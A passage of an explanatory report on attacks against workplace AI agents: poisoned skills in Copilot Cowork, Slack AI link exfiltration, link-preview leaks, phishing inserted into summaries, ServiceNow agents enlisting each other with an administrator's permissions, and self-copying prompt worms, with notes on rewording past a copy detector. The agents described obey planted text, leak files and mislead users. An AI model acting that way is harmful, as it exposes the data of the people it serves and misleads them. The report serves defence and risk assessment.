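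According to Cowork's application card, Microsoft had tested whether someone could manipulate the agent into emailing unintended recipients, acting without proper approval or bypassing permission limits. PromptArmor's attack stayed within Cowork's rules, so testing whether the agent obeyed them would not reveal that one of them was mistaken. The message went to an accepted recipient, the rules required no approval, and the user had permission to open every file.

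### Five trials, and a more thorough model

The attack succeeded in all five of PromptArmor's trials. Whenever Cowork used the skill, it followed the planted instructions, regardless of how the user worded the request.

The attack succeeded in all five trials, so it was no fluke, but its success rate remains uncertain. If the true rate were 55%, there would still be about a 5% chance (0.55⁵) of five successes in a row. The rate also applies only to users who have already uploaded the poisoned file. It doesn't measure how often employees install skills from strangers, which would matter at least as much to a company estimating its risk.

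PromptArmor first ran the attack with Cowork's model setting on "Auto", which switched between two of Anthropic's models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the more capable Claude Opus 4.7. PromptArmor then repeated the attack using the same skill file, with Opus 4.7 selected directly. The second attack leaked the same files, along with every document used in the user's earlier Cowork sessions that week.

Opus, the better model, did not recognise the trick and used its extra ability to search more thoroughly for what the skill requested. An employee would value that thoroughness in an honest recap. The comparison is loose because Auto could also choose Opus, and a later model may still be more careful. By general release in June, Cowork ran on Claude Opus 4.8, which PromptArmor had not included in these trials. Still, the result is a good reason not to treat a model upgrade as a substitute for controls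 on outgoing data.

### The same leak every Friday

A weekly recap is a natural use for Cowork's scheduled tasks. The preview version allowed five per user. After activating a task, users could start it immediately, to watch the first run and approve its actions, or wait for the next scheduled time.

PromptArmor argues that scheduling makes the attack worse because nobody is present to stop it. This is true of many attacks, but it is the weaker part of the argument here, because watching even the first run would not have helped much. Someone watching the demonstration would have seen Cowork search for recent files and post a recap, as requested, with the suspicious content out of sight. The message was exempt from approval, so Cowork never asked for it.

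The more serious problem is that the attack can repeat. A poisoned skill stays in OneDrive until someone removes it, so each Friday's run could collect links to that week's new documents. The user would expect the message and might keep opening it for months. Microsoft makes a "Don't ask again" permission expire at the end of the conversation, which limits the damage if a user grants it carelessly, but it placed no similar limit on custom skills, which Cowork discovers again each time.

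### What a company can change

PromptArmor's main advice is to reduce what employees can access, since Cowork can access everything they can. Many companies have old project sites open to the whole staff, or teams whose former members never lost access. PromptArmor's *Securing Microsoft Copilot Cowork* (2026), a guide for administrators that ends with an offer of its services, recommends regular access reviews and limits on which sites Copilot can search. These measures are worthwhile even without an agent, but they cannot protect the files an employee needs, which an attacker is likely to want most.

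A more direct measure is to block downloads from sensitive SharePoint sites, or for files with a particular sensitivity label. Cowork can still read a protected file and use it in an answer, but it can't obtain a download link, so the attack as PromptArmor demonstrated it would fail for that file. However, employees can then open the file only in a browser, not in desktop Word or Excel, and can't download, print or sync it. A finance team that works in large spreadsheets would probably refuse these restrictions, although finance files are among those that most need protection. The block also doesn't stop an agent from copying a few figures from the document into an image address, as in EchoLeak, so excerpts can still leak even when whole files can't.

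PromptArmor also recommends that an administrator approve each custom skill before use. A careful reviewer might have caught the five bad lines. But each employee can have up to 50 skills, each with as many as 20 companion files, so a large company could have a lot to read, and employees would have to wait for tools they can now make in a minute. Administrators would also need a way to detect later changes, because an attacker who can write to an employee's OneDrive could alter a skill after its approval, and Cowork would load the new version automatically. Reviewing a small library of skills and banning the rest for staff who handle sensitive data seems more realistic than checking everything.

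The guide also advises companies to forbid "Don't ask again" for actions such as sending email and posting in Teams. Each action would then need its own approval, which would interrupt people more often and might lead them to click without reading. The advice is reasonable for messages to other people, but it would have made no difference to the May attack, in which Cowork did not request approval.

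None of these measures closes the exemption, which only Microsoft can do. PromptArmor suggests limiting Cowork to a pilot for executives and staff in finance, legal and other sensitive roles until controls are in place. It might be wiser to leave those groups out of the pilot, since their files would do the most damage if leaked.

### Microsoft's response and the rules since June

PromptArmor treated the exemption as a risk in Cowork's design rather than a specific bug, and published it so that users would know the risk they were accepting. That is rather generous to Microsoft, because its documentation promised that Cowork would ask for approval before actions that it took without asking.

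Microsoft does not appear to have replied publicly to the finding. It did mitigate a different Cowork flaw that an attacker could exploit through a skill. According to PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Controlled by Attacker, Bypassing Sandbox*, PromptArmor reported that flaw on 24 June 2026, and Microsoft confirmed the mitigation on 19 August.

Cowork became generally available in June. ITPro's *Copilot Cowork is now generally available* describes new plugins, a choice of models, spending limits and governance features, but no change to approvals. Microsoft requires an administrator to enable usage-based billing before employees get Cowork, so a company can first decide who should have it and on what terms.

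The approval options at release were much the same as in the preview. Microsoft again wrote in *Copilot Cowork common questions* that Cowork shows a prompt before a sensitive action like sending an email or posting in Teams, and again did not mention messages to oneself.

By August, Microsoft was using different wording in its help page for new users, which listed "actions involving other people, such as sending emails or messages" among the actions that need approval. A message from Alice's agent to Alice involves no other people, so this would be accurate even if the exemption were still in force. The wording may be an unannounced correction or a loose description written without the exemption in mind. A company can test its own version by having an employee ask Cowork to send that employee a harmless note.

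On the August page, Microsoft also promises that Copilot submits personal information to another service or website only when the user approves. PromptArmor's attack would not have broken this promise, at least on a literal reading, because Cowork only wrote a message, and Teams later made the request to the attacker's site. The advice on prompt injection has a similar gap. Microsoft tells users to be wary if Copilot visits unexpected sites, asks for unfamiliar approvals or attempts actions they did not intend, but the user in the demonstration would have seen only the recap they had requested.

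Microsoft is planning stricter approval for Copilot Studio, its product for building custom agents. A September entry on its product roadmap (Microsoft, 2026) describes a switch that makes an agent pause before it uses a chosen tool, regardless of its instructions. The entry listed the feature as still in development. If the switch covers every use of the email tool, even messages to the user will wait for approval. However, the approver can also allow the tool for the rest of the session, and later messages would then go out without review.

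## Links posted in workplace chat: Slack AI, link previews and phishing

Copilot Cowork's Teams message leaked data through images, but an agent can also do harm with an ordinary link. Many companies teach their staff to distrust links from strangers, yet they routinely follow links from colleagues and office software. An outsider who can steer a company's agent can use it to send links that staff would ignore in an email from an unknown address.

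### Slack AI in August 2024

Slack AI lets employees ask questions about their company's Slack messages in ordinary language. PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection* describes how someone with an account in a company's Slack workspace, perhaps a contractor, could use Slack AI to steal secrets from channels they can't open.

Slack AI answered questions by searching the employee's private channels and every public channel in the workspace, including those the employee had never joined. The attacker created a public channel with no other members and posted an instruction there. Hardly anyone would notice a new channel in a large workspace because it already has so many.

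In PromptArmor's example, the victim had saved an API key, a kind of password that programs use, in a private channel with no other members. When the victim asked Slack AI for the key, the search retrieved both that message and the attacker's. The model followed the attacker's instruction and displayed what looked like a loading error instead of the key, with a link to log in again. The link's query string contained the key. The attacker did not need to know where the key was, because Slack AI found it using the victim's permissions.

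The key left the company only if the victim clicked the link. Hovering over the link would have shown an unfamiliar address with the key at the end, but few people would check a login prompt that came from Slack's assistant. Slack AI was supposed to cite every message it used, but it cited only the victim's private channel. The attacker's message also did not appear on the first page of search results, so an investigator would have struggled to find it.

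PromptArmor also showed a version of the attack that did not steal data directly. An employee asked for a summary of someone's messages from that day, such as their manager's, and Slack AI answered with a phishing link. This time the citation led to the attacker's channel. PromptArmor concluded that the citations were fairly random, which makes them a poor safeguard. A citation would also help only if the employee opened it before the phishing link.

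Slack could have prevented the theft by letting Slack AI display only links copied exactly from its sources. The model had assembled the full address containing the key, so that address did not appear in any message. The same rule would not have stopped the phishing link, because the attacker could write out the whole address in a message. To stop that link, Slack would have needed a list of approved sites or some other check on the destination.

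### How Slack responded

PromptArmor reported the flaw on 14 August 2024 and sent more videos and screenshots when Slack asked for them. On 19 August, Slack replied that the evidence was insufficient. It said the information in the first video came from a public channel, and letting all members search public channels was "intended behavior".

Slack's reply described public channels accurately but missed the problem, which was that an attacker's instruction in a public message could expose an API key from a private channel. PromptArmor was fairly forgiving. It praised the security team's quick responses and noted how poorly the whole industry understood prompt injection.

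PromptArmor published its account on 20 August, and Slack released a patch the same day. Slack (2024) wrote that someone with an account in the same workspace could phish users for certain data "under very limited and specific circumstances", and that it had no evidence of unauthorised access to customer data. Slack did not explain in the statement what the patch changed, so customers could not tell whether it had restricted the links, filtered the instructions or altered the search.

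The flaw may have been exploitable in more circumstances than Slack suggested. On the day PromptArmor reported it, Slack AI also began using uploaded files and connected Google Drive documents in its answers. An attacker could then succeed without a Slack account if an employee downloaded a PDF containing hidden instructions and uploaded it to Slack. PromptArmor predicted this attack but had finished testing before the change. The prediction was reasonable, and PromptArmor advised administrators to keep documents out of Slack AI's answers until Slack had resolved the issue.

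### When the chat program opens the link

The victim of the Slack AI attack had to click a link, but a link preview can make the click unnecessary. Slack says in its developer documentation that it crawls posted links to build previews.

Johann Rehberger warned of this in 2024 in *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks* ("unfurling" is Slack's word for building a preview). He also showed that developers whose apps post to Slack can easily stop it from fetching links and media automatically by adding a setting for each to the message. Willison (2024) shared the warning on 21 August, the day after PromptArmor published the Slack AI attack, and said he had not thought of this route before.

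The problem was still common in February 2026, when PromptArmor set up a public website for testing agents in chat programs. Visitors could have an agent post a link to the site and see whether the chat program requested it, and what data the request contained. They could then report which agent they had used, or report a pairing that had produced no request. PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* gives the results as charts, and Intelligibberish's *Link Previews Are Leaking Your Data to AI Agents Without a Click* lists these pairings:

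| Chat program | Agent | Did a preview request go out? |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Teams | Copilot Studio | Yes |
| Slack | Cursor's Slack bot | Yes |
| Slack | Claude | No |
| Discord | OpenClaw | Yes |
| Discord | BoltBot | Yes |
| Telegram | OpenClaw | Yes |
| WhatsApp | OpenClaw | No |
| Signal | OpenClaw, run in a Docker container | No |
| Snapchat | SnapAI | Yes |

Apostol's *AI Agents Leak Data via Messaging App Link Previews* likewise lists Teams with Copilot Studio and Slack with certain bots among the pairings of messaging app and AI agent that leaked data.

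These results are useful but rough, because they come from volunteers whose settings may have differed. A "No" may not hold for another version of the same agent. Teams with Copilot Studio produced the largest share of the preview requests, but perhaps only because more people tried it. The test did not measure how easily an outsider could steer each agent into writing such a link.

Still, the table shows that the outcome depends on both the agent and the chat program. OpenClaw, an agent that people talk to through messaging apps, leaked data in Discord and Telegram but not in WhatsApp or Signal. Slack fetched links from Cursor's bot but not from Claude. A company would therefore have to test an agent again before connecting it to a different chat program.

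### Who can turn the preview off

In Slack, the developer of the posting app can disable link previews for each message. In Telegram, the person running an OpenClaw agent can disable them in OpenClaw's configuration file. Previews were on by default, however, and someone unaware of the risk would have had no reason to look for the setting.

PromptArmor wants chat companies to offer developers settings for link previews, and to consider letting customers change them for a single chat or channel. It wants agent developers to use these settings or let their users choose. PromptArmor therefore divides responsibility between chat companies and agent developers, although Apostol reports that it wants chat companies to take most of it.

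Developers deserve some of the blame, because Slack's setting had existed since at least 2024 and Cursor's bot still leaked data. But a protection that every developer has to remember will often fail. Chat programs would be safer if they skipped previews on messages from agents unless the developer asked for them. People would lose a title and a picture, which seems a minor loss in a channel where an agent handles private data.

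PromptArmor, Apostol and Intelligibberish report no reply from Microsoft, Slack or any other chat company. Intelligibberish mentions only that OpenAI had published guidance on safe links for agents, which addresses the same kind of attack.

To prevent a leak through a link preview, a person would have to approve the message before the agent posts it. Deleting a strange link within a minute is already too late, because the chat service has requested the link to build the preview. The company's own network monitoring may not catch this request, which typically comes from the chat service's servers and doesn't pass through the company's firewall.

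With link previews off, the link stays in the channel, but data leaks only if someone clicks it, as with Slack AI. Turning previews off does not make a link to a fake login page any less dangerous.

### Summaries that contain an attacker's links

*CO-PILOT, DISENGAGE AUTOPHISH*, published in March 2026 by the identity security company Permiso, shows how an AI summary can make a phishing link look trustworthy. In tests on Microsoft Copilot, the attacker's email looked ordinary but ended with instructions for Copilot that common formatting tricks could hide from the reader. When the recipient asked for a summary, Copilot sometimes added a false security alert with a link.

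The result depended on where the employee asked for the summary. The "Summarize" button in Outlook detected and refused a crude attempt, but it became less predictable when the email was longer and more realistic. Outlook's Copilot side panel was usually safer. Copilot in Teams was the most likely to write a normal summary and then add the attacker's text. Permiso gives no success rates, so the size of these differences is unclear. But an employee whose request fails in Outlook may well try again in Teams without knowing it has weaker protection.

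In some tests, Copilot also looked up recent Teams messages and put their contents into the attacker's link, so clicking it could have sent them to the attacker. Microsoft reproduced the behaviour five days after Permiso reported it and finished fixing it on 11 March, about seven weeks after the report.

Permiso's *ChatGPhish*, published on 29 May, extends the idea from email to web pages. An attacker adds instructions to a page, and a visitor using Firefox asks ChatGPT to summarise it. In Permiso's demonstration, ChatGPT summarised the page accurately, then displayed a notice that a new device had joined the user's account, with a link to the attacker's site. Nothing in the answer showed that the notice came from the page. Permiso got the same result with a GitHub project page and a page on its own server. It stresses that Firefox was not at fault.

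An email has to get past a company's spam filter and link scanner, but an employee finds a web page through normal browsing. The page can be a genuine guide or article that the employee has good reason to read.

ChatGPT also automatically loaded images from the page's author, which could be used, for example, to display a QR code in the answer. An employee who scans the code opens the attacker's site on a phone, where the office computer's list of blocked sites does not apply. The employee also cannot hover over a QR code to see where it leads, and the computer's password manager cannot check the login page's address.

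The automatic image request also leaked some information, but much less than EchoLeak or Cowork's message. It showed the attacker the user's IP address, browser type and the time of the answer. These details can confirm that a particular person read a particular page through ChatGPT, which might help the attacker plan a later attack. Permiso's first report to OpenAI had "Data Exfiltration" in its title, but Permiso did not show ChatGPT sending out private files or conversations. ChatGPhish is therefore mainly a phishing method.

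OpenAI was harder to persuade than Microsoft. It could not reproduce the problem from Permiso's report of 29 April, which it found insufficiently detailed, and Permiso sent a fuller version on 1 May. OpenAI's disclosure programme first classified the report as not applicable, then as a duplicate of an earlier one, which suggests that OpenAI already knew of the issue. On 7 May Permiso again asked OpenAI to clarify the wider impact. Permiso's timeline records no fix before publication.

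Andi Ahmeti, the researcher behind both findings, told TechNadu in *When Third-Party Content Appears Inside ChatGPT Responses, Trust Gets Transferred Unintentionally* that this was a "trust boundary problem" more than a problem with the model. That seems right, because even if a model sometimes repeats a stranger's text, the program that displays the answer can still mark which parts came from the page, show links as plain text and block the page's images. Readers would sometimes have to copy an address by hand, which would also make them look at it.

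In Permiso's tests, only the person who asked for the summary saw the link, but an agent that posts summaries to a team channel would show it to every member.

### What hijacked employee accounts reveal

Criminals have long used real employees' accounts to send harmful links, which security researchers call lateral phishing. *Detecting and Characterizing Lateral Phishing at Scale* (Ho, Cidon and colleagues, 2019) examines 113 million emails that employees of 92 organisations sent between April and October 2018. All 92 were customers of the security company Barracuda Networks, which took part in the research. The study covers human accounts that attackers had taken over, not AI agents.

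The researchers used staff reports and their own detector to find 154 hijacked accounts in 33 organisations. They had chosen 23 of those organisations because of earlier reports of lateral phishing, so the 69 organisations they chose at random give a better measure of how common it was. Ten of the 69 (14%) had at least one incident within seven months.

At least 17 of the 154 hijacked accounts (11%) led to the takeover of other accounts, 23 in total. Ho and colleagues could not see who entered their password, so they inferred each takeover from later emails. If Bob received a phishing email from Alice's account and his account soon sent a very similar one, they counted his account as taken over through hers. This method misses victims outside the organisation and those whose accounts the attacker did not use for more phishing, so the true number is probably higher.

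Most recipients did not fall for the messages. The attackers who succeeded gained a median of one account for every 542 colleagues they contacted. Across all 154 accounts, the emails reached 41,740 colleagues, or roughly 1,800 for each known takeover. The danger comes from volume, because an attacker who messages a whole company needs only one person to type in a password.

An attacker using an internal account benefits from a name that colleagues recognise, and the emails pass the technical checks that expose forged senders because they come from the company's own account. In one case, the attacker answered recipients who asked whether the email was genuine, then deleted the exchange from the mailbox. Ho and colleagues did not compare these emails with identical ones from strangers, so their figures do not show how much difference the familiar name made.

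Staff also did not reliably report incidents. In the last four months of the study, 49 of the 110 known incidents were found only by the detector. A company that relies on employees to report bad links from its agent can expect many to go unreported.

Only 7% of the incidents used content specific to the recipient or organisation, and 3 of 180 addressed the recipient by name. Most emails mentioned a shared document or a problem with the recipient's account. Ho and colleagues suggest that the attackers did not think it worth their time to read old mail for better material. An agent with access to the mailbox could read it in seconds and write a different message to each colleague, so attacks through an agent might succeed more often than these did.

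The detector could give some help with links that agents post in chat. It caught 87% of the incidents in those last four months, with fewer than four false alarms per million emails. It relied most heavily on how obscure the linked site was, which a company could check just as well when an agent writes the message. The number of recipients, its next most important clue, would be nearly useless in a team channel, where every message reaches everyone. The researchers also had no good way to judge links to file-sharing services like SharePoint or Google Drive without opening them, and office agents often post such links.

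### What researchers have tested with agents

Attackers can manipulate agents into sending phishing messages. In an experiment reported in the 2025 paper *Commercial LLM Agents Are Already Vulnerable to Simple Yet Dangerous Attacks*, researchers manipulated an agent into emailing its owner's contacts. The deceptive emails came from the owner's real account and carried the owner's name, much like emails from a hijacked account, but the attacker did not need the owner's password.

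*Your Mailbox Is Mine* (2025) tests attacks on real email applications, including the sending of phishing emails. Some of the applications let the agent act without asking the user to confirm each action, while six required confirmation for sensitive operations. Confirmation gives a human the chance to stop an action, but the paper also describes a manipulated agent giving its user a false version of an email. A user who reviews messages only through the agent's summaries could therefore approve something different from what they think they are approving.

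These experiments do not show whether colleagues would click. *AgentPhishing* (2026), a benchmark from October, tests whether phishing emails can fool agents. Its emails were synthetic, and no human participants received them. People might trust an agent's message less than a colleague's because they know that software wrote it, or more because they assume the company has vetted the software. Under delegated identity, they may not realise that an agent sent it. The takeover rates from 2018 are therefore a reason for concern, but not an estimate for agents. They also do not cover self-copying messages, in which one agent's email steers the next agent without a person clicking anything.

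Some evidence suggests that real attackers are trying to steer agents. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) reports on searches of the public web by Google and the security company Forcepoint. Both found planted instructions, including pranks and attempts to steal data or money. Google counted 32% more malicious cases in February 2026 than in November 2025. Neither company found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign, though Forcepoint saw the same templates on several sites, which suggests that some attackers share tools. Google's search covered public websites but not social media, and it could not have found an instruction in a company's own Slack channel, where PromptArmor planted its test message in 2024.

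## One agent instructing another: ServiceNow and self-copying emails

A link in a team channel does harm only if a person clicks it or a chat program fetches it. Planted text can do harm without either step when agents read each other's messages and hand each other work. An agent steered by planted text can enlist another agent that has tools it lacks, or send a message that steers the recipient's agent. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) treats this movement between agents, programs and users as a separate attack stage that needs its own defences. The distinction is useful because a company can give its most exposed agents very few tools and still be at risk if those agents can call on more capable agents.

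### How ServiceNow's agents find each other

ServiceNow sells software that companies use to run IT help desks and other internal services. Employees report problems by opening tickets, which the AI agents in ServiceNow's Now Assist product can read, sort and update. In November 2025, the security company AppOmni described how text in a ticket could lead one Now Assist agent to enlist another. Aaron Costello, who then led AppOmni's research on business software, tested this.

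Now Assist agents can pass work to each other through a feature called agent discovery, even if no developer has linked them in a workflow. When a task needs another agent, a component called the Orchestrator searches for the most suitable one, and another, the ReAct Engine, delegates the task to it.

Discovery works only if the underlying language model supports it, the agents are on the same team, and each agent is marked as discoverable. All three conditions were true by default. Both models that customers could choose supported discovery, and publishing agents to the same chat channel put them on one team and made them discoverable, often without the customer realising it.

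### A ticket read with an administrator's permissions

Costello published two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents to a channel that only an administrator could use. One agent sorted incident tickets into categories, and the other could read, create and update records. Costello then opened a ticket with instructions planted in its description, using an account that could open tickets but not read other people's.

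When the administrator set the first agent to work on that ticket, it followed the instructions and enlisted the second agent. The second agent read a ticket that Costello's account could not open and copied its contents into the ticket Costello had written, where the account could read them. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout.

The second agent's tools ran with the administrator's permissions. By default, Now Assist agents act with the permissions of whoever started the task, regardless of who wrote the text they are reading. The rule that David C credits to Willison and Bista would have prevented the leak. While reading a ticket from the weaker account, the agents would have had only that account's access, so they could not have opened the other ticket. The rule would also restrict the agents' work very little here, because sorting one ticket rarely requires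 reading someone else's.

In this test, the data went to an insider with an ordinary account and never left the company's system, so blocking outside images and links would not have helped. In other tests, Costello got the agents to give a user administrator rights and, where the customer had set up outgoing email, to send data outside.

### Supervised mode and ServiceNow's reply

A Now Assist tool can run autonomously or in supervised mode, in which the user reviews each action before it happens. AppOmni recommends supervised mode for every tool that can send email or create, read, change or delete records, and writes that these attacks succeed only when tools run autonomously.

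That is slightly too confident, since a hurried user may approve a bad action anyway. But this checkpoint is more likely to work than an approval dialog would have been against PromptArmor's attack on Copilot Cowork, where the message looked like the recap the user had requested. An administrator who asks an agent to sort a ticket, and then sees a request to copy another ticket's text into it, has an obvious reason to refuse. Supervised mode needs a person present, though, and a company with thousands of tickets a day may have bought the agents to avoid that.

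If an administrator turns on one system-wide setting, any agent with at least one autonomous tool runs all its tools autonomously, including those set to supervised mode. ServiceNow leaves this setting off by default, but a company that relies on supervised mode should check that it is still off.

ServiceNow told AppOmni that the agents' behaviour was intended, and updated its documentation to make the settings clearer. The Hacker News (2025) quotes Costello as calling the discovery alarming because it was "expected behavior as defined by certain default configuration options" and not a bug in the AI.

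Like Slack's reply in 2024, this one described a feature accurately but did not address what the feature made possible. Each of ServiceNow's defaults is reasonable alone, but together they let a stranger's text reach every tool the team of agents can use. Better documentation helps only the customers who read it. ServiceNow could instead have kept newly published agents undiscoverable until an administrator decided which other agents could call them.

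AppOmni's other main advice is to split agents into small teams, each with only the agents needed for one kind of task. A ticket-sorting agent then couldn't reach one that edits records. This protection works without human supervision, but it gives up some of the convenience of discovery, and a steered agent can still misuse whatever its own team can do.

AppOmni also advises companies to monitor their agents and compare each task with the tools the agents used for it. A sorting task that ends with an edit to a ticket's description would stand out. The advice is sensible, although AppOmni has an interest in it. On 19 November, AppOmni (2025) announced AgentGuard, a product that monitors Now Assist agents and blocks attacks like this one.

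### Morris II: an email that copies itself

Costello's agents all worked on one company's platform, but email connects agents at different companies. More than a year earlier, in *Here Comes The AI Worm*, Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024) had tested a message that made an AI email assistant include private information and a copy of the message in its next email, so that the recipient's assistant could do the same. They named the message Morris II after the Morris worm, which spread across the early internet in 1988.

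The first experiments, from March 2024, used Gemini Pro, ChatGPT 4.0 and LLaVA, a model that can also read images. The emails came from the researchers' own mailboxes, and the targets were virtual machines on their laptops. For a later version of the paper, which has fuller measurements, Cohen and colleagues built a simple email assistant and tested it on the mail of 20 employees of Enron, a bankrupt energy company whose emails are public. Each mailbox held 50 received emails, 50 sent emails and the planted message.

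Before writing, the assistant searched the mailbox for relevant emails and gave them to the model along with the request. The message could spread only if the search found it and the model then included private details in the new email and repeated the planted text word for word. With Gemini 1.5 Flash and 20 emails in the model's context, this happened about 20% of the time when the assistant wrote a reply or expanded an employee's draft. It happened less often when the assistant had only a subject line, because the search was less likely to find the message.

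Cohen and colleagues conclude that the message would reach a new assistant once in every five emails. This is probably too high for a real office, because the assistant picked 20 emails, about a fifth of the test mailbox, and so had a good chance of including any given one. An assistant that picks 20 emails out of 10,000 would find the planted message far less often, unless the message closely matched what the employee was writing about. The count is too low in one respect, because it leaves out reworded copies that might still have worked.

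The researchers also passed the message along chains of 20 employees, assuming the search found it every time. It kept copying itself and leaking data in more than 90% of cases up to the eleventh step, and in 40% to 80% by the twentieth, depending on how many other emails the model had in its context. Across the four models compared, the rate stayed near 100% throughout with Claude 3.5 Sonnet but fell to 64% with Gemini 1.5 Pro. These models are old, so the figures are mostly of historical interest.

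Morris II would have been poorly suited to stealing data. The planted text affected what the assistant wrote but not where the email went, so the private details went to whoever the employee was writing to, not to the attacker. The details were also unreliable. In a test with 10 emails in its context, the model made up about a quarter of the email addresses it listed. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an attacker might use the method to embarrass people, or to spread spam or phishing links.

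### When the spread grows and when it dies out

Epidemiologists measure spread with a reproduction number, R, which is the average number of new cases that each case causes. For a self-copying email, a simple version is

R = m × p

Here m is the number of emails an infected assistant sends to uninfected assistants before someone removes the planted text from its mailbox, and p is the chance that each of those emails infects its recipient's assistant.

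If R is below 1, each round of infections is smaller than the last on average, and the spread dies out. If R is above 1, the rounds tend to grow until few uninfected assistants are left. With the 20% from Morris II as p, R equals 1 when each infected assistant sends five emails. If each sends three, R is 0.6, and a single infection leads to an average of 1 ÷ (1 − 0.6) = 2.5 infected assistants in total, including the first. If each sends ten, R is 2, so new infections double each round and the tenth round adds about 1,000.

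A human checkpoint on outgoing mail lowers R because some copies never leave. If reviewers stop a share c of them, the formula becomes R = m × p × (1 − c). The table again uses 20% for p:

| Emails per infected assistant | R with no review | R if reviewers stop half | R if reviewers stop 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 40 | 8 | 4 | 0.8 |

Reviewers can end the spread without catching every copy, but they have to catch a larger share when the assistant is busier. At 40 emails, they need to stop more than 87.5%. Review may work better in practice than in the formula, since an employee who notices one strange draft will probably report it. Someone can then clean the mailbox, which reduces m as well.

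Cohen and colleagues in effect assumed no human review when they arrived at their 20% figure. Their assistant only wrote drafts for an employee to send, but the experiments counted every draft as sent. An employee who read one would have found a block of odd instructions and a list of private details from other emails. The researchers acknowledge that an attacker could hide the instructions, but that a person checking the draft would still see the private details.

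Two kinds of agent can also sustain a spread together that neither could sustain alone. Suppose each infected mail assistant or chat agent infects, on average, 0.6 agents of its own kind and 0.5 of the other. Each infection then causes 1.1 more, although R within each kind is only 0.6. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) gives a similar example with invented figures, in which the combined R is 1.092. Isolating the agents from outside systems and limiting where planted text can persist reduces it to 0.381. A company that tests its mail assistant and its chat agent separately could therefore wrongly conclude that it is safe.

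### A detector for copied text

Cohen and colleagues proposed a detector called the Virtual Donkey. It compares each new email with the emails the model read before writing it, using three standard measures of textual overlap. If the match is suspiciously close, the detector warns the user, who decides whether to send the email. It is fast and uses little computing power because it doesn't need a second language model.

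In the researchers' main test, the detector caught every self-copying email and raised a false alarm for 1.5% of ordinary ones. At that rate, an employee who sends 40 emails a day would see about three false alarms a week and perhaps never a real one, and would soon start ignoring the warnings. The detector was less accurate on Hillary Clinton's published emails than on Enron's. Cohen and colleagues did not test it against an attacker who knew how it worked.

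*Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (Xiao, 2026) tested a later public version of the detector in November, using a chain of three email agents. The planted text told each agent to do a harmless sum with a ticket number and pass the procedure on. Each agent received a new number, so it could not get the right answer by copying the previous agent's answer. Xiao counted an email as a working copy if the next two agents both did the sum correctly.

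With the model GPT-6 Luna, 19 of 72 attempts produced a working copy, and the detector missed 8 of the 19. Rewording can remove the overlap that the detector looks for while leaving the instruction intact. The detector also flagged 70 of 192 legitimate replies, nearly all when the user had asked the agent to quote a message or reuse a template. These two kinds of request made up half of the legitimate tasks, so the false alarm rate in an ordinary office would probably be lower. A stricter threshold, meant to reduce false alarms, still produced 15 and caught only one working copy.

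Xiao also found that the detector's published error rates at fixed thresholds were calculated incorrectly. They came from points estimated along a curve, and counting the errors directly changed at least one of the two rates for each of the 21 versions of the detector.

GPT-6.1 Sol did not pass the instruction on in any of its 72 chains. This is encouraging but does not show that p is zero. If the 72 attempts were independent, a p of 4% would still produce no successes about 5% of the time. With p at 4%, the number of infected assistants would grow if each one sent more than 25 emails. Xiao also had not adapted the planted text to Sol, as a determined attacker would.

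### Has it happened outside tests?

By late 2026, there was no public record of a self-copying message spreading between workplace assistants outside tests. Matsuoka, who reviewed evidence up to 5 August, describes Morris II as proof that the method is feasible, not as a worm seen on public email systems. ZombieAgent, an attack on ChatGPT's connected accounts, was also a demonstration by researchers.

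OpenAI reported a similar finding in September. According to *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026), its automated attack-testing system had found planted text that agents copied into emails, files and code comments. OpenAI saw no effects outside simulated tools, and its published examples show one agent copying the text, not a chain of agents. OpenAI plans to train future models to resist such text.

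iTnews' *Microsoft can't kill dogged researcher's Copilot for Word worm* reports on a demonstration in which Håkon Måløy, a Norwegian data scientist, used formatting to hide instructions in a Word document. When Copilot used the document as a source for a new report, it halved the financial figures and copied the hidden instructions into the report. The new report could then infect others, even after someone deleted the original document. Willison (2026) calls it a full self-replicating worm.

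Måløy told Microsoft about the attack in March and published in July, after two attempted fixes had failed to stop it for long. The second fix moved Copilot for Word to a newer model, and Måløy got past it within a day.

An employee could read the whole report before sharing it and still pass the instructions on. Unlike the Morris II emails, the report contained no list of private details, and the wrong figures looked like any others. In the formula, c would be close to zero even with a careful reviewer. Software that removes hidden text from a document before Copilot reads it would help more here than another approval step.

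Results from other experiments differ on how much a written warning to the agent helps. *AgentWorm* (2026) describes attacks on OpenClaw in which one message could write itself into an agent's startup file and spread to other agents. According to Matsuoka's summary, the attacks succeeded in 63% of 2,250 trials. The most specific warning only reduced the success rate from 65% to 37%, while running the agent in a sandbox that stopped it from changing its own configuration reduced the rate to zero. *AgentWorm* predicts that in real use the attacks would spread more slowly and succeed less often at each step, partly because real channels are full of other messages.

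By contrast, *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) found that a brief warning made agents almost immune. The paper studied ideas that agents persuade each other to adopt, for example in a team of six working on a coding project, and rated the risk as "real but currently limited". A warning may work better against persuasion than against text disguised as a routine instruction. The sandbox is safer in any case, because it does not depend on the model's judgement.

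The closest real incidents involved worms made of ordinary program code, which didn't have to persuade a language model of anything. Matsuoka describes Shai-Hulud 2.0, which in November 2025 stole credentials and copied itself through 796 packages in a public library of software components. A related worm in May 2026 also added commands to the settings of coding agents, and the agents ran those commands at the start of each session.

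## Leaks with no attacker: PixelLeak and the tests of ordinary office tasks

Agents also expose company data when nobody has planted instructions. On 29 September 2026, the security company Glow reported that coding agents had put internal screenshots on public GitHub pages. Glow's *PixelLeak* counts more than 13,000 images from over 300 organisations, including a Fortune 500 travel company and a leading AI developer. TechRadar's *AI models are sharing sensitive data from tech companies* puts the number of organisations at 343.

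### Why the agents made screenshots public

Each case that Glow investigated began with a developer asking an agent to prove that a visual change to a program, such as a fix to a page's layout, had worked. The company kept its code in a private repository, a project on GitHub that only approved people can open. Colleagues review each change in a pull request, a page that shows what the developer wants to alter. For a visual change, they want screenshots from before and after.

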